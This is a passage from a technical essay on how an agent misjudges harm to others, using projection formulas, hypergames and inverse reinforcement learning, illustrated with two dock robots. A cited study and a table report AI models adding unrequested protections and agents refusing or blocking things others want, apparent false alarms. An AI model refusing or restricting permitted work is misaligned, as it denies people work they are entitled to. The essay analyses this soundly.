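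To get the harm bound, we substitute V for W and V̂ for U. The divergence is then at most 2λnε, and doubling this limit gives 4λnε. Perrier's middle expression gives a tighter bound of 2λnε because it compares the errors for the two actions directly.

Perrier's result assumes that the set of affordable bundles is compact and that both functions are upper semicontinuous, which together ensure that best bundles exist. It also assumes that the divergence is bounded and that the owner receives what the agent picks. An agent that chooses among a few actions meets the mathematical conditions automatically.

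The assumption of a common scale is harder to satisfy. U and W must use the same units for their difference to be meaningful. An agent whose objective was exactly ten times its owner's welfare would always choose correctly, even though the divergence could be enormous. But a scale error can change what a harm-averse agent chooses, as A's error at the dock shows.

When one delegate instructs another, the last delegate's divergence from the owner's welfare is the sum of the divergences introduced at each step. Similarly, if A relies on a monitoring program's estimate of B's loss, and that program relies on another program's estimate, A's estimate includes the errors of both.

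### Projection as a formula

The bounds allow for any pattern of error. Projection causes a particular pattern, for which economists have a simple formula. Gagnon-Bartsch, Pagnozzi and Rosato (2021), in *Projection of Private Values in Auctions*, assume that a bidder i who values an item at t_i perceives bidder j's value as

t̂_j = αt_i + (1 − α)t_j.

The parameter α is the degree of projection. At 0 the bidder does not project, and at 1 the bidder believes that others share their taste exactly. In one of the paper's examples, Bruce and Sheila bid for a Melbourne flat that people value at AU$500,000 on average. Bruce values it at $300,000 and Sheila at $700,000. If α is 0.5, Bruce expects a typical rival to value it at $400,000, and Sheila expects $600,000. Gagnon-Bartsch and Rosato (2024), in *Quality Is in the Eye of the Beholder*, later applied the idea to shoppers who judge a product's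 quality by how much of it others buy.

If we replace values with rewards, the formula becomes

û_j = (1 − α)u_j + αu_i.

Here u_i is the reward that A would get in B's place, not the reward that A gets by acting. *Failures in Forecasting* (Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch, 2023) models projection this way. Someone who predicts how much of a tedious task another person will do partly bases the prediction on how burdensome the task currently is for them. At the dock, the relevant figure is therefore the 2 that A would lose by missing a slot, not the 5 that A gains by taking B's.

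The perception gap under projection is α(u_i − u_j). Projection therefore causes no error when the two agents value the outcome equally, and the error grows with the difference between their valuations.

At the dock, û_B(a) = (1 − α)(−10) + α(−2) = −10 + 8α, and the baseline is 0 for both robots, so the perceived harm is 10 − 8α. With λ = 1, A takes the slot when 5 > 10 − 8α, that is, when α > 0.625.

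| α | Perceived harm | A's score for taking the slot | A's choice | True net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | −5 | leaves it | 0 |
| 0.5 | 6 | −1 | leaves it | 0 |
| 0.625 | 5 | 0 | indifferent | 0 or −5 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 1 | takes it | −5 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | takes it | −5 |

At α = 0.75, A estimates the harm at 4, expects a net gain of 1, and causes a net loss of 5. At α = 0.5, A underestimates the harm by 4, but this causes no loss because A still makes the right choice. The loss jumps from 0 to 5 when α passes the threshold of 0.625. At the threshold, the spread of the gap is 8 × 0.625 = 5, so the loss is as large as the bound allows.

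The threshold depends on how much A would gain from the slot. If A gained 8, it would take the slot at any α above 0.25. For comparison, Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch estimated a similar weight in people at 0.23, or 0.41 under another assumption about effort costs. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) found no significant projection.

A higher λ can make up for an underestimate of harm. With λ = 2, α has to exceed about 0.94 before A takes the slot. With λ at 2.5 or above, A never takes it, because even full projection leaves a perceived harm of 2, and 2.5 × 2 equals A's gain. But raising λ only works if A still sees some harm.

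### Getting the sign wrong

Suppose A can pass an extra job to B. A has charge to spare and would gain 4 from such a job. B would have to abandon work it had already started, and loses 6. Under projection, A estimates the change in B's reward as

(1 − α)(−6) + α(4) = −6 + 10α.

The perceived harm falls as α rises and reaches zero at α = 0.6. Above that, A thinks its action will benefit B. At α = 0.75, for example, it expects B to gain 1.5. This is a *missed harm*. Raising λ, the weight A gives to harm, does not prevent it, because any λ multiplied by a perceived harm of zero is zero, so A can still go ahead.

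A can also raise a *false alarm*, seeing harm in an act that helps B. Suppose A can send B back to its bay an hour early. B gains 4, because it can recharge, while A would lose 6 worth of work in B's place. A's estimate of the change is (1 − α)(4) + α(−6) = 4 − 10α, so A sees harm once α exceeds 0.4. If A would gain 1 from having the aisle to itself, it leaves B where it is once α exceeds 0.5 with λ = 1, or about 0.43 with λ = 3, so more harm aversion makes the mistake more likely here.

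A's objective also understates the loss from the false alarm. The two robots together lose 5, but the objective includes only A's missed gain of 1, because the harm is zero whether B gains 4 or nothing.

If A can overrule B and wrongly believes that B's choice would harm B, A may intervene paternalistically. *Knowledge and Freedom* (2024) models a person who either imposes one of two options on someone else or lets them choose. She has to rely on her own perception of the other person's utility. Every utility in the model is 0 or 1, so she can get the other person's order of preference wrong but not its strength. The paper cites experiments in which people's interventions correlated with their own preferences, as would be expected if they projected those preferences onto others. If she lets the other person choose, the result no longer depends on her estimate.

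Random errors cause false alarms as well, even when they average zero. Suppose an action makes no difference to B, and A's estimate of the change in B's reward is equally likely to be 3 too high or 3 too low. Half the time A sees a harm of 3. The other half it sees a gain, which counts as no harm, so the perceived harm averages 1.5. With 100 bystanders in B's position, A would on average see a total harm of 150 where there is none. A harm-averse agent with noisy estimates of many others' rewards may therefore do very little.

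False alarms can be hard to tell from correct judgements in practice. Cassel and colleagues asked models to build experiments on other models, and the models sometimes added unrequested protections for the subjects. In 29% of the experiments that gave subjects impossible tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 added a way for the subject to leave. That could be concern for the subject, but Cassel and colleagues point out that it could also be a general aversion to anything that resembles harm.

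Across the models, protections appeared in 3% of the impossible-task experiments that measured reward hacking (gaming the way a task is scored), but in 43% of those where the user was just curious to watch the subject spiral. We would have to know the subjects' true rewards to tell which assessments were wrong. If the subjects had nothing to lose, all these protections were false alarms, but if they did have something to lose, most of the reward-hacking experiments involved a missed harm.

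### Ranking victims, and four kinds of error

Sometimes A has to harm someone and can only choose whom. If every option affects the others in the same way, and A projects equally onto all of them, A still ranks their losses correctly. But it underestimates the differences between those losses, which are multiplied by 1 − α. At α = 0.75, two robots that would lose 10 and 2 from a missed slot appear to lose 4 and 2.

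The ranking of harms can reverse when the victims lose different things. Suppose A has to delay either B's charge or a delivery to C. B would lose 10 from a delayed charge, where A would lose 2, and C would lose 6 from a late delivery, where A would lose 9. A perceives these harms as 10 − 8α and 6 + 3α, so the order reverses once α exceeds 4/11, or about 0.36. At α = 0.5, A sees a harm of 6 to B and 7.5 to C, so it delays B's charge, which does 10 units of harm when delaying the delivery would have done 6.

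The examples cover four kinds of error, which call for different responses.

| Error | Truth and estimate | How it shows in practice | Effect of raising λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed harm | There is harm, but A sees none | A acts without hesitation or precautions, and complaints take it by surprise | None |
| False alarm | There is no harm, but A sees some | A refuses or blocks things that others want, and they do them when free to choose | More refusals |
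| Wrong size | A sees harm, but too much or too little | A warns the right agents but offers the wrong compensation, or accepts a bad trade | Offsets underestimates, worsens overestimates |
| Wrong ranking of victims | A sees the smaller harm as the larger | A goes out of its way to protect one agent and hurts another more | None, if A's own reward is the same either way |

False alarms are probably the easiest errors to overlook. A missed harm leaves a victim who may complain, but after a false alarm usually nothing happens, and the agent who would have gained may never learn that there was a choice. Someone who tunes λ in response to complaints will therefore tend to set it too high.

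In all these calculations, only A makes a choice. When others choose too, correct estimates don't guarantee a good result. Sourbut and colleagues give the example of two self-driving cars that can each take the motorway, for a reward of 6, or a beach road, for a reward of 2. If both take the same road, congestion lowers each car's reward by 3 on the motorway or 2 on the beach road. The motorway is better for each car whatever the other does, so both take it and get 3 each, when they would have averaged 4 by taking different roads. Sourbut and colleagues prove that such losses can be arbitrarily large even when each machine shares its owner's preferences exactly and responds perfectly to the others.

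## Allowing for other agents' mistaken beliefs

The harm that A does to B also depends on how B responds, and B acts on its own estimate of what A wants. Suppose B wrongly believes that A is desperate for the charging slot and will take it whatever happens. B heads for a distant dock without waiting to find out, and stops mid-shift on the way. B loses 10 whether A takes the slot or leaves it, so taking the slot does no harm. A could know B's rewards exactly and still put the harm at 10 by assuming that B would have used the slot.

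Most game theory avoids this problem by assuming that all players see the same game. *Hypergame theory*, which P. G. Bennett proposed in 1977, drops that assumption.

### Hypergames and their levels

A *hypergame* is a set of perceived games, one for each player. Each perceived game contains the players, actions and preferences that the player believes are involved. Trencsenyi and colleagues illustrate this with a game of rock-paper-scissors in which one player doesn't realise that scissors is allowed. That player sees a game with two actions, while the opponent sees one with three.

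A hypergame's level depends on what the players know about differences in how they see the game. At level 0, everyone sees the same game, so there is no misperception. At level 1, the players see different games, but each assumes that the others see the same game it does. At level 2, at least one player knows that another sees a different game, and can plan around the other's mistake. Trencsenyi and colleagues stop at level 3, because people seldom reason more deeply than that.

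Bakker, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2019), in *Hypergames and Cyber-Physical Security for Control Systems*, have a compact notation for this. G is the game, p(A, G) is A's perception of it, and p(AB, G) is A's idea of how B perceives it. In a level-1 hypergame,

p(A, G) ≠ p(B, G), but p(AB, G) = p(A, G) and p(BA, G) = p(B, G).

If A notices the difference, p(AB, G) no longer equals p(A, G), and the hypergame is at level 2. Bakker and colleagues use such hypergames to study attacks on industrial control systems. The attacker feeds the controller false data, so the controller makes the best decision for the system the data describes rather than the real one. The attacker can do damage this way without altering the system itself.

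The Fall of France in 1940 is the classic example. In Bennett and Dando's 1979 analysis, the French command considered reinforcing either the Maginot Line or the north, and expected Germany to attack at one of the two. It did not consider an attack through the Ardennes, because the terrain was difficult. *Hypergame Rationalisability* (Trencsenyi, 2025) reconstructs the analysis with outcomes ranked from 0 to 5, where higher is better. Among the outcomes that France considered, Germany did better by attacking in the north whatever France did, so it made sense for France to reinforce the north. Once France had done so, an attack in the north ranked 3 for Germany, but an attack through the Ardennes ranked 5 for Germany and 0 for France.

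Germany's knowledge of the Ardennes route does not fully explain its choice to attack there. A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of actions in which no player can gain by changing only its own action. If France had also been considering a counter-attack in the Ardennes, the only equilibrium would have been for Germany to attack in the north while France prepared for the Ardennes. Attacking through the Ardennes made sense if Germany expected France to go north, and Bennett and Dando suppose that German intelligence had discovered the French plan. On that assumption, Germany knew what game France thought it was playing, which makes this a level-2 hypergame.

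France's mistake was about actions. The reconstruction assumes that both commands judged the value of outcomes equally well, so France had no perception gap for any outcome it considered. An agent can be right about everyone's rewards and still be surprised by an option it overlooked.

### Two agents that expect each other to defect

Mistakes about rewards can also lead to a bad outcome when both players make them. In the following game, each cell shows A's true reward and then B's.

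| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Each player does best by matching the other. If the other player cooperates, a player gets 4 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If the other defects, the player gets 2 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are therefore both equilibria.

Now suppose each player knows its own rewards but wrongly thinks the other would get 5, rather than 3, by defecting alone. In A's perceived game, B prefers to defect whatever A does, because B would get 5 instead of 4 if A cooperates and 2 instead of 0 if A defects. A expects B to defect, so A defects too. B reasons the same way about A, so they get 2 each when they could have had 4 each by cooperating.

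The harm that A's defection does to B depends on the comparison.

| Comparison | B's reward in the comparison | B's actual reward | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cooperates and B still defects, by A's beliefs | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| A cooperates and B still defects, by true rewards | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Both cooperate, by true rewards | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The first figure, the perceived harm, is too high by 2, the size of A's error about what B would get by defecting alone. The second figure is the harm from A's action by itself, because the players choose at the same time and B would have defected anyway.

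The third figure is the utility B lost because of the two mistakes together. Attributing all of this loss to A's action would be unfair, since A could not have brought about mutual cooperation alone. The formula that Beckers and colleagues use supports this. Even if B's default utility is 4, the harm is min(4, 3) − 2 = 1, because A could have given B at most 3 by acting differently. The figure of 2 is more relevant to someone who could have corrected both beliefs, such as a developer who built both agents.

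So far the players have cared only about their own rewards. Suppose A now subtracts the perceived harm from its own reward, with λ = 1. A still expects B to defect, so it scores defecting at 2 − 3 = −1 and cooperating at 0, and cooperates. If B does the same, both get 4. They reach the best outcome only because they overestimate the harm. With the correct figure of 1, A would have scored defecting at 2 − 1 = 1 and defected. However, if only A is averse to harm, B defects, and A gets 0 while B gets 3.

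### Why the mistake lasts

If the two players care only about their own rewards and play the game repeatedly, they never discover their mistake. Each expects the other to defect, sees it defect, and gets the 2 it expected. The belief about the 5 applies only when one player defects alone, which never happens.

Sasaki and Kijima, in *Preservation of Misperceptions*, call such an outcome a *stable hyper Nash equilibrium*, meaning an equilibrium in every player's perceived game. Everyone does what the others expect, so nobody has a reason to revise or discuss their beliefs.

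They contrast this with a couple who have to choose separately between a boxing match and a concert. He prefers boxing and she prefers music, but both would rather be together than apart. He wrongly thinks that she has no interest in boxing, so he goes to the concert. She wrongly thinks that he has no interest in music, so she goes to the boxing. Each unexpectedly ends up alone at the event they like less. This obvious failure gives them good reason to find out what the other wants, so their mistakes are easier to correct than ones that produce the expected result.

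Sasaki and Kijima also prove that if players are wrong only about one another's payoffs, every stable outcome is an equilibrium of the true game. This is because each player knows its own payoffs and, in a stable outcome, is already making its best reply to what the others actually do. Such mistakes can therefore keep players in the worse of two equilibria, but not in an outcome that any one player would want to leave by itself if it knew the truth. In a Prisoner's Dilemma between self-interested players, mutual defection is the only equilibrium, so correcting their beliefs about payoffs would not lead to lasting cooperation.

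Correcting only one player may not help either. Suppose A learns what B would really get by defecting alone. If A knows that B is still mistaken about A, it predicts that B will defect, so it defects as before. If A assumes that B now knows the truth too, it may cooperate and get 0. In a similar example from Sasaki and Kijima, mutual cooperation looks possible to one player but not to the other, and the player who thinks it possible can end up with its worst outcome.

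A related idea in economics is *self-confirming equilibrium*, in which each player chooses the best action given beliefs that the resulting play cannot disprove. Battigalli introduced it in 1987, and Fudenberg and Levine independently in 1993. In *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, Formenti (2026) extends it to players who suspect that all their models of the situation are wrong. He shows that such beliefs can support fewer outcomes when feedback is more informative.

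But better feedback about actions would not help A and B, because each already predicts the other's action correctly. They need evidence about an outcome that never occurs. A could test its belief by cooperating once, which would lower its reward by 2 for that round. B would then get 3 for defecting alone, but A would learn this only if it could observe B's reward as well as B's action.

### Bayesian games and common priors

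The standard model of players who don't know one another's payoffs is the *Bayesian game*, which John Harsanyi introduced in 1967. Each player has a *type*, which determines its payoffs and its beliefs about the other players' types. Most such models also assume a *common prior*, under which all players start with the same probabilities for every combination of types and update them correctly after learning their own type.

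To put A and B in a Bayesian game, suppose there are two types of player, one that would get 5 by defecting alone and one that would get 3. Each player has a probability q of being the first type, independently of the other, and both know this. The first type always defects. If players of the second type cooperate with one another, a player of that type does at least as well by cooperating as by defecting when

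4(1 − q) ≥ 3(1 − q) + 2q,

that is, when q is at most 1/3. In the hypergame, A and B are both the second type, but each is certain that the other is the first.

If the common prior matches the true frequencies, A will misjudge some partners, but the harm it expects will be right on average across many of them. Players in a hypergame have no such guarantee and may be wrong about every partner in the same direction.

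Sasaki and Kijima (2012), in *Hypergames and Bayesian Games*, show that any hypergame can be rewritten as a Bayesian game if we drop the assumption of a common prior. In one of their examples, one player thinks the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma and the other thinks it is Chicken, in which mutual defection is the worst outcome for both. In the Bayesian version, each player wrongly assigns probability 1 to the other sharing its view.

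The rewriting can even handle an action that a player has overlooked, by including it with an infinitely bad payoff for whoever takes it. For the Fall of France, this would mean that the French command had considered a German attack through the Ardennes and thought it would be disastrous for Germany. That predicts the same French decision, but it is less convincing than saying the command never considered the attack. Bakker and colleagues mention this as one reason to keep hypergames. Another is that stability under misperception has no equivalent in the Bayesian version.

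### When payments reveal valuations

Players can correct their beliefs about each other's rewards when ordinary behaviour reveals something about them. *Dynamic Hypergame for Task Assignment in Multi-platform Mobile Crowdsensing Under Incomplete Information* (2026) models competing companies that pay phone owners to collect data, such as noise measurements or photographs. Each company values each owner's work at an amount its rivals don't know. An owner who turns down a company's offer in favour of a rival's tells the company what the rival paid. A profit-seeking company won't pay more than the work is worth to it, so the payment is a lower bound on the rival's valuation. Each company starts by estimating this valuation at zero and raises its estimate to the highest payment it has heard about.

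For example, suppose an owner's work is worth 10 to a rival, which pays 4, then 7, then 6. The company's estimate of this value rises from 0 to 4 and then to 7, where it stays. The size of the perception gap falls from 10 to 6 and then to 3. The paper's main theorem is that the total gap never grows and settles at some limit, which may be above zero. The gap can persist because a rival that can hire the owner for 7 has no reason to offer 10. The companies sometimes offer their full valuation when experimenting with offers, and this can reveal the true value.

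The remaining gap affects the assessment of harm. If the rival values hiring the owner at 10 and would have paid 4, it loses 10 − 4 = 6 by being outbid. A company that estimates the rival's valuation at 7 puts that loss at 3. If the estimate is a lower bound on the rival's valuation, the harm figure is also a lower bound.

The theorem depends on four assumptions:

- Each company maximises its expected profit, given what it believes about its rivals.
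- Owners report rival payments truthfully.
- Valuations have an upper limit.
- The companies experiment less over time, but slowly enough that the rates of experimentation add up to infinity while their squares have a finite sum.

The proof also treats the valuations as fixed. The second assumption seems the least likely to hold. Owners share this information because they hope for better offers, which also gives them a reason to exaggerate. Since the company always keeps the highest figure it has heard, one exaggerated report can raise its estimate permanently.

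The fourth assumption requires the rates of experimentation to have an infinite sum and their squares to have a finite one. The paper's own algorithm doesn't meet both conditions, because it multiplies the rate by a constant in every round. If the constant is below 1, the sum of the rates is finite, and if it is exactly 1, the sum of their squares is infinite. But the basic argument doesn't need this assumption, because an estimate that can only rise and never passes the true value must converge to some value.

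In simulations, a version in which the companies also had to learn their own valuations achieved 99.1% of the total welfare possible with full information. A comparable learning method that kept no estimates of rivals achieved 52.9%. The companies therefore gained a lot from modelling their rivals, even though their estimates started at zero.

### Projection in auctions and trade

The mistaken 5 made both players worse off, but a perception gap does not always reduce welfare. Economists have used the projection formula with weight α to predict how markets behave when people project their own tastes onto others. *Mechanism Design without Rational Expectations* (2023) explains that each bidder in an auction then plays an equilibrium of a perceived game, in which projection distorts the other bidders' values. In Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues' model, bidders also assume that everyone shares their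 view of those values, so the auction is a level-1 hypergame.

In a first-price auction, everyone submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays that bid. Bidders should offer less than the item is worth to them, or they gain nothing by winning. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues prove that projection makes them bid too much. Sheila, who values the Melbourne flat at $700,000, bids too much because she overestimates how much others want it. More surprisingly, Bruce, who values it at $300,000 and underestimates how much a typical rival wants it, also bids too much.

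We can see why by assuming that values are spread evenly between zero and $1 million. With two bidders, the best bid in equilibrium is the average of the rival values below one's own. Without projection, that is $150,000 for Bruce and $350,000 for Sheila. If α is 0.5, Bruce thinks that rival values run from $150,000 to $650,000. Those below his own value average $225,000, so he bids that. He bids more because he underestimates how many people value the flat much less than he does, and so expects closer competition than there is. By the same reasoning, Sheila bids $525,000.

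Sheila wins with or without projection. Projection makes her pay $175,000 more, but the seller receives that money, so total welfare is unchanged. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues find that projection can even increase efficiency in a first-price auction. A seller who knows about the bias sets a lower minimum price, which makes a sale more likely.

In a second-price auction, the winner pays the second-highest bid. When each bidder's value depends only on their own taste, bidding that value is the best strategy whatever others do, so projection has no effect. Misjudging other bidders changes behaviour only if the rules make the best bid depend on what those bidders do.

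Projection does cause trouble when bidders also have to learn from one another. Suppose the flat needs repairs, nobody knows the exact cost, and the price rises until only one bidder remains. A third bidder, Priscilla, drops out early. Sheila assumes that Priscilla likes the neighbourhood as much as she does, so she concludes that Priscilla expects expensive repairs. Sheila may then drop out too, even though she values the flat most.

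Bidders in experiments often bid too much in first-price auctions, as the theory predicts. But risk aversion or other factors could also explain this, so overbidding alone does not show that people project. *Payment Design under Belief Disagreement* (2026) distinguishes taste projection from *information projection*, in which people overestimate how much of their private information others have. People can make that mistake without thinking that others value things as they do. Finding out whether people or language-model negotiators project their rewards requires separate tests.

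Projection can also help a buyer and a seller agree. Each normally holds out for a better price, so some trades that would benefit both fail. According to Gagnon-Bartsch's *Taste Projection in Bilateral Trade*, when the buyer's and seller's values are private and independent, projection leads sellers to ask for less and buyers to offer more, so more of these trades succeed.

For example, suppose the seller's and the buyer's values are each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. They name their prices at the same time, and trade at the midpoint if the buyer offers at least what the seller asks. In a well-known equilibrium of this game, a seller who values the item at 40 asks for about 51.7, and a buyer who values it at 60 offers about 48.3. They don't trade, although they could have shared a gain of 20.

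If both project with α = 0.5, each names a price halfway between its usual one and its true value. The seller asks for about 45.8, the buyer offers about 54.2, and they trade at 50. Each thinks the other's value is close to its own, so it sees little to gain by holding out for a better price. They trade whenever the buyer values the item at least 10 more than the seller does, compared with at least 25 more without projection. Some worthwhile trades still fail, but two mistaken agents do better here than two well-informed ones.

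This result also depends on the setting. Gagnon-Bartsch finds that projection makes efficient trade less likely when both sides care about the item's quality and neither knows it for certain. Each trader overestimates how much of the other's price reflects information about quality, and so becomes too suspicious of the deal.

### Working back from actions to beliefs

The calculations so far start from beliefs and predict actions. Trencsenyi's method instead starts from a game and an outcome that looks irrational, and searches for perceived games that would make sense of that outcome. A logic program generates candidate games and keeps those that meet a chosen standard. The strong standard, like Sasaki and Kijima's definition of stable outcomes, requires the outcome to be an equilibrium in every player's perceived game. The weak standard requires only that each player's action belong to some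 equilibrium of that player's perceived game.

For the Fall of France, the program had to use the weak standard because the French game did not contain the German attack. It kept the French game fixed and searched for German perceived games that would explain the attack. It found only one, in which Germany expects France to reinforce the north. This matches the explanation Bennett and Dando had reached by hand.

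In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the method left many more explanations possible. Trencsenyi asked which attitudes could explain mutual cooperation, and allowed players to be selfish, altruistic, hostile or cooperative. Four perceived games met the strong standard. In each, a player is altruistic or cooperative and believes that the other player is also altruistic or cooperative. Each player could perceive any of these four games, so 16 level-2 hypergames could explain the same pair of actions.

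The method currently handles only two players, and its perceived games rank outcomes without measuring how much better one is than another. It can therefore suggest why an agent acted as it did, but it cannot provide the size of the differences between outcomes, which a harm assessment needs.

The game between A and B shows that an outcome can reveal little about those sizes. Suppose an observer sees both players defect and wants to know x, the reward A thinks B would get by defecting alone. Mutual defection is an equilibrium of A's perceived game whatever x is, because this requires only that each player prefer 2 to 0. But the harm A thinks it is doing is x − 2, or zero if x is below 2, so the observer cannot tell from the defection whether A believes it is doing B no harm or a great deal.

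## Inferring other agents' rewards from their behaviour

One outcome reveals little about what an agent wants, but A can watch B for months. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is the main formal method for turning such observations into an estimate of B's rewards. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for behaviour that earns a lot of reward. The inverse version starts from the behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it. It has three steps:

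1. Observe what B does in each situation, or *state*, and estimate how often B takes each action there. These probabilities make up B's policy.
2. Assume a *behavioural model*, which is a rule for how rewards produce behaviour.
3. Solve for the rewards that would produce B's policy under that rule.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) distinguishes two uses of inverse reinforcement learning. One is to copy an expert's skill, in which case the inferred reward need not be what the expert wants, as long as the copy performs well. The other is to find out what an agent wants, which requires the inferred reward to be right. Assessing harm is a demanding example of the second use, because it requires knowing the sizes of the rewards as well as their order.

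Most researchers use one of three behavioural models. Under *optimality*, B always takes a best action. Under the *softmax* rule, also known as Boltzmann rationality, B is more likely to take better actions but sometimes makes mistakes. Under *maximal causal entropy*, B maximises its reward plus a bonus for varying its actions.

### What B's defence of its slot reveals

Suppose other robots sometimes try to take B's slot, and B can either defend it or yield. Under the softmax rule, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the total reward B can expect after taking that action. With two options, this becomes

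P(defend) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βΔ)),

where Δ is how much more B gets by defending than by yielding. The number β is B's *rationality*. At zero B chooses at random, and the higher β is, the more reliably B picks the better option. If defending costs nothing and always works, Δ is what B loses by giving up the slot.

A sees B defend its slot 88% of the time, so βΔ = ln(0.88/0.12), which is about 2. The loss Δ is therefore about 2 if β is 1, and about 10 if β is 0.2. If A instead assumes that B always takes a best action, the inferred loss is 0, because B would then sometimes defend and sometimes yield only if it were indifferent between the two.

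| A's assumption about B | B's inferred loss | A's score for taking the slot (λ = 1) | A's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 0 | 5 | takes the slot |
| Softmax, β = 1 | 2 | 3 | takes the slot |
| Softmax, β = 0.2 | 10 | −5 | leaves the slot |

More observations of the same choice narrow A's estimate of the product but don't let A separate β from Δ. With 95% confidence, A can put the product between about 1.4 and 2.6 after 100 challenges, and between about 1.9 and 2.1 after 10,000. Even a β of −0.2 and a Δ of −10 fit the data, which would mean the robot wants to lose its slot and keeps choosing the option it likes less.

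A could learn β from a choice whose stakes it already knows. Suppose B often picks between two routes, one of which lets it do 5 more units of work, and takes the better route 73% of the time. Then β = ln(0.73/0.27)/5, or about 0.2, which puts the loss from the slot at 10. This assumes that B is as careful about slots as about routes. Learning rewards and the behavioural model together from one set of data is much harder. Skalse and Abate cite a 2018 proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that an algorithm that prefers simple joint explanations cannot do it reliably.

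### What stays ambiguous when the model is right

Skalse and Abate prove that if B really follows the softmax rule, and A knows β and has unlimited data, A can determine B's rewards except for two kinds of change. The same holds for maximal causal entropy if A knows the weight on the entropy bonus.

One of these changes is *potential shaping*. Pick any number Φ(s) for each state s, and replace the reward for moving from s to s′ with

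R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here γ is the discount factor, which makes a reward count for less the later it comes. The other change is *S′-redistribution*. When an action can lead to several states, we can raise the reward for reaching one and lower the reward for reaching another, provided the average stays the same.

Neither change affects how B would rank policies in the environment where A observed it, so someone who only wants to choose for B in that environment can ignore both. If A assumes that B acts optimally, more of B's reward is left undetermined, because any change that keeps the best actions best is consistent with the same behaviour. Except in an environment with one state and two actions, A then can't recover B's ranking of policies. A could learn which option B likes most without learning how bad the alternatives are.

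The effect of potential shaping on harm depends on what the harm measure compares. When we add up B's discounted rewards over time, the γΦ(s′) that B gains on reaching a state cancels the Φ(s′) it loses on leaving. Only the first term remains, so the total from a starting state s falls by Φ(s) whatever B does. Two courses of events that begin in the same state shift by the same amount, and the difference between them stays the same. But if V(s) is the total B can expect from state s onwards, then for two states s and t,

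V′(s) − V′(t) = V(s) − V(t) − [Φ(s) − Φ(t)].

Since Φ can be anything, B's behaviour does not fix this difference.

For example, suppose B can expect rewards worth 20 from now on with a full battery and 10 with a flat one. If we set Φ at 10 for a full battery and 0 for a flat one, B can expect 10 either way. With γ at 0.9, B now gets 9 extra for reaching a full battery and 10 less afterwards. Discounted by one step, that 10 is worth 9, so the two changes cancel and B makes the same choices as before. An assessor who compares B before and after its battery ran down would find a loss of 10 with the original rewards and no loss with the new ones. Unruh's proposal to compare people with how they were before therefore needs evidence beyond their choices. The counterfactual comparison avoids this problem, as long as both alternatives start from the same state and the assessor counts every reward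 from that state onwards.

S′-redistribution can also distort the counterfactual comparison. Suppose that each time B heads for the dock, there is a 50% chance that A takes the slot, which B can't influence. B gets −10 if A takes the slot and 0 if A leaves it, an average of −5. If B instead got −5 in both cases, the average would be the same and B would behave the same way, but A would do no harm by taking the slot. To learn how much B minds losing the slot, A has to watch B make choices that affect whether it keeps it.

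The same example shows why inferred rewards may not carry over to new conditions. If A starts taking the slot every time, one set of rewards predicts −10 per visit and the other −5. Skalse and Abate prove that after any change in how actions lead to outcomes, however small, rewards inferred under any of the three models may no longer identify B's best policy. Whatever A has observed, some of the reward functions that fit will be as far apart in the new environment as the STARC distance allows. This matters because assessors often have to judge harm under conditions that nobody has observed. Observing B in several environments helps, as Cao and colleagues showed in 2021. For example, A could compare B's behaviour on days when other robots often take the slot with its behaviour on days when they never do.

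### When the model is wrong

Real agents don't follow any of these models exactly. For instance, people value the near future more than a constant discount factor allows, and many dislike risk. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) worked out which mistakes about the behavioural model are harmless, and found that this depends on what the observer wants to know.

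| Assumed model | To find B's best policies | To rank all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | Harmless if B takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | Only a wrong β is harmless |
| Maximal causal entropy | No simple description | Only a wrong weight on the bonus is harmless |
| Optimality | No mistake is harmless | Cannot rank them even without a mistake |

The softmax model is therefore a much safer assumption than optimality for someone who wants to do what B likes best. But a wrong value of β, the one mistake that leaves the full ranking intact, still seriously distorts A's assessment of harm. If A assumes that β is 1 when it is 0.2, every difference it infers is a fifth of the true size. This is the scale error with k = 0.2 that led A to take the slot.

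*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* finds that a nearly correct model of behaviour does not guarantee nearly correct inferred rewards. If a model makes behaviour vary continuously with rewards, as softmax does, two almost identical policies can come from almost opposite reward functions. For example, under softmax, a robot that defends its slot 50.1% of the time prefers to keep it, while one that defends it 49.9% of the time prefers to lose it.

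Mistaking one of these two robots for the other hardly changes the assessed harm, because with β at 0.2 their losses are about 0.02 and −0.02. STARC distances make the mistake look enormous because they ignore scale. The dangerous errors involve robots that almost always defend their slots. A robot that defends its slot 99% of the time would lose about 23, and one that defends it 99.9% of the time would lose about 35. A needs hundreds of observations to tell these two apart, so its estimates are least reliable for the agents that would lose the most.

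The paper also proves that a slightly wrong discount factor, or a slightly wrong idea of how actions lead to outcomes, can produce an error of about 0.5 on the STARC scale, which is about as bad as picking a reward function at random. These are worst cases over all possible reward functions, and an observer who can rule some out in advance may do much better. In experiments by Chan and colleagues in 2021, wrong models of behaviour led to large errors, but the errors shrank as the models improved.

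### B's behaviour also depends on what it thinks of A

Other agents are part of B's environment, so an observer who is wrong about what B expects them to do is wrong about how B thinks actions lead to outcomes. Suppose that losing the slot would cost B 10, that defending it costs 1 in lost work, and that B thinks A will back down with probability q. By defending, B expects to gain

Δ = 10q − 1.

If q is 0.3, then Δ is 2, and with β at 1, B defends its slot 88% of the time. A might know β and the cost of defending, but assume that B expects to succeed every time. A then sets the loss minus 1 equal to 2, which gives a loss of 3. Since this is less than its gain of 5, A takes the slot.

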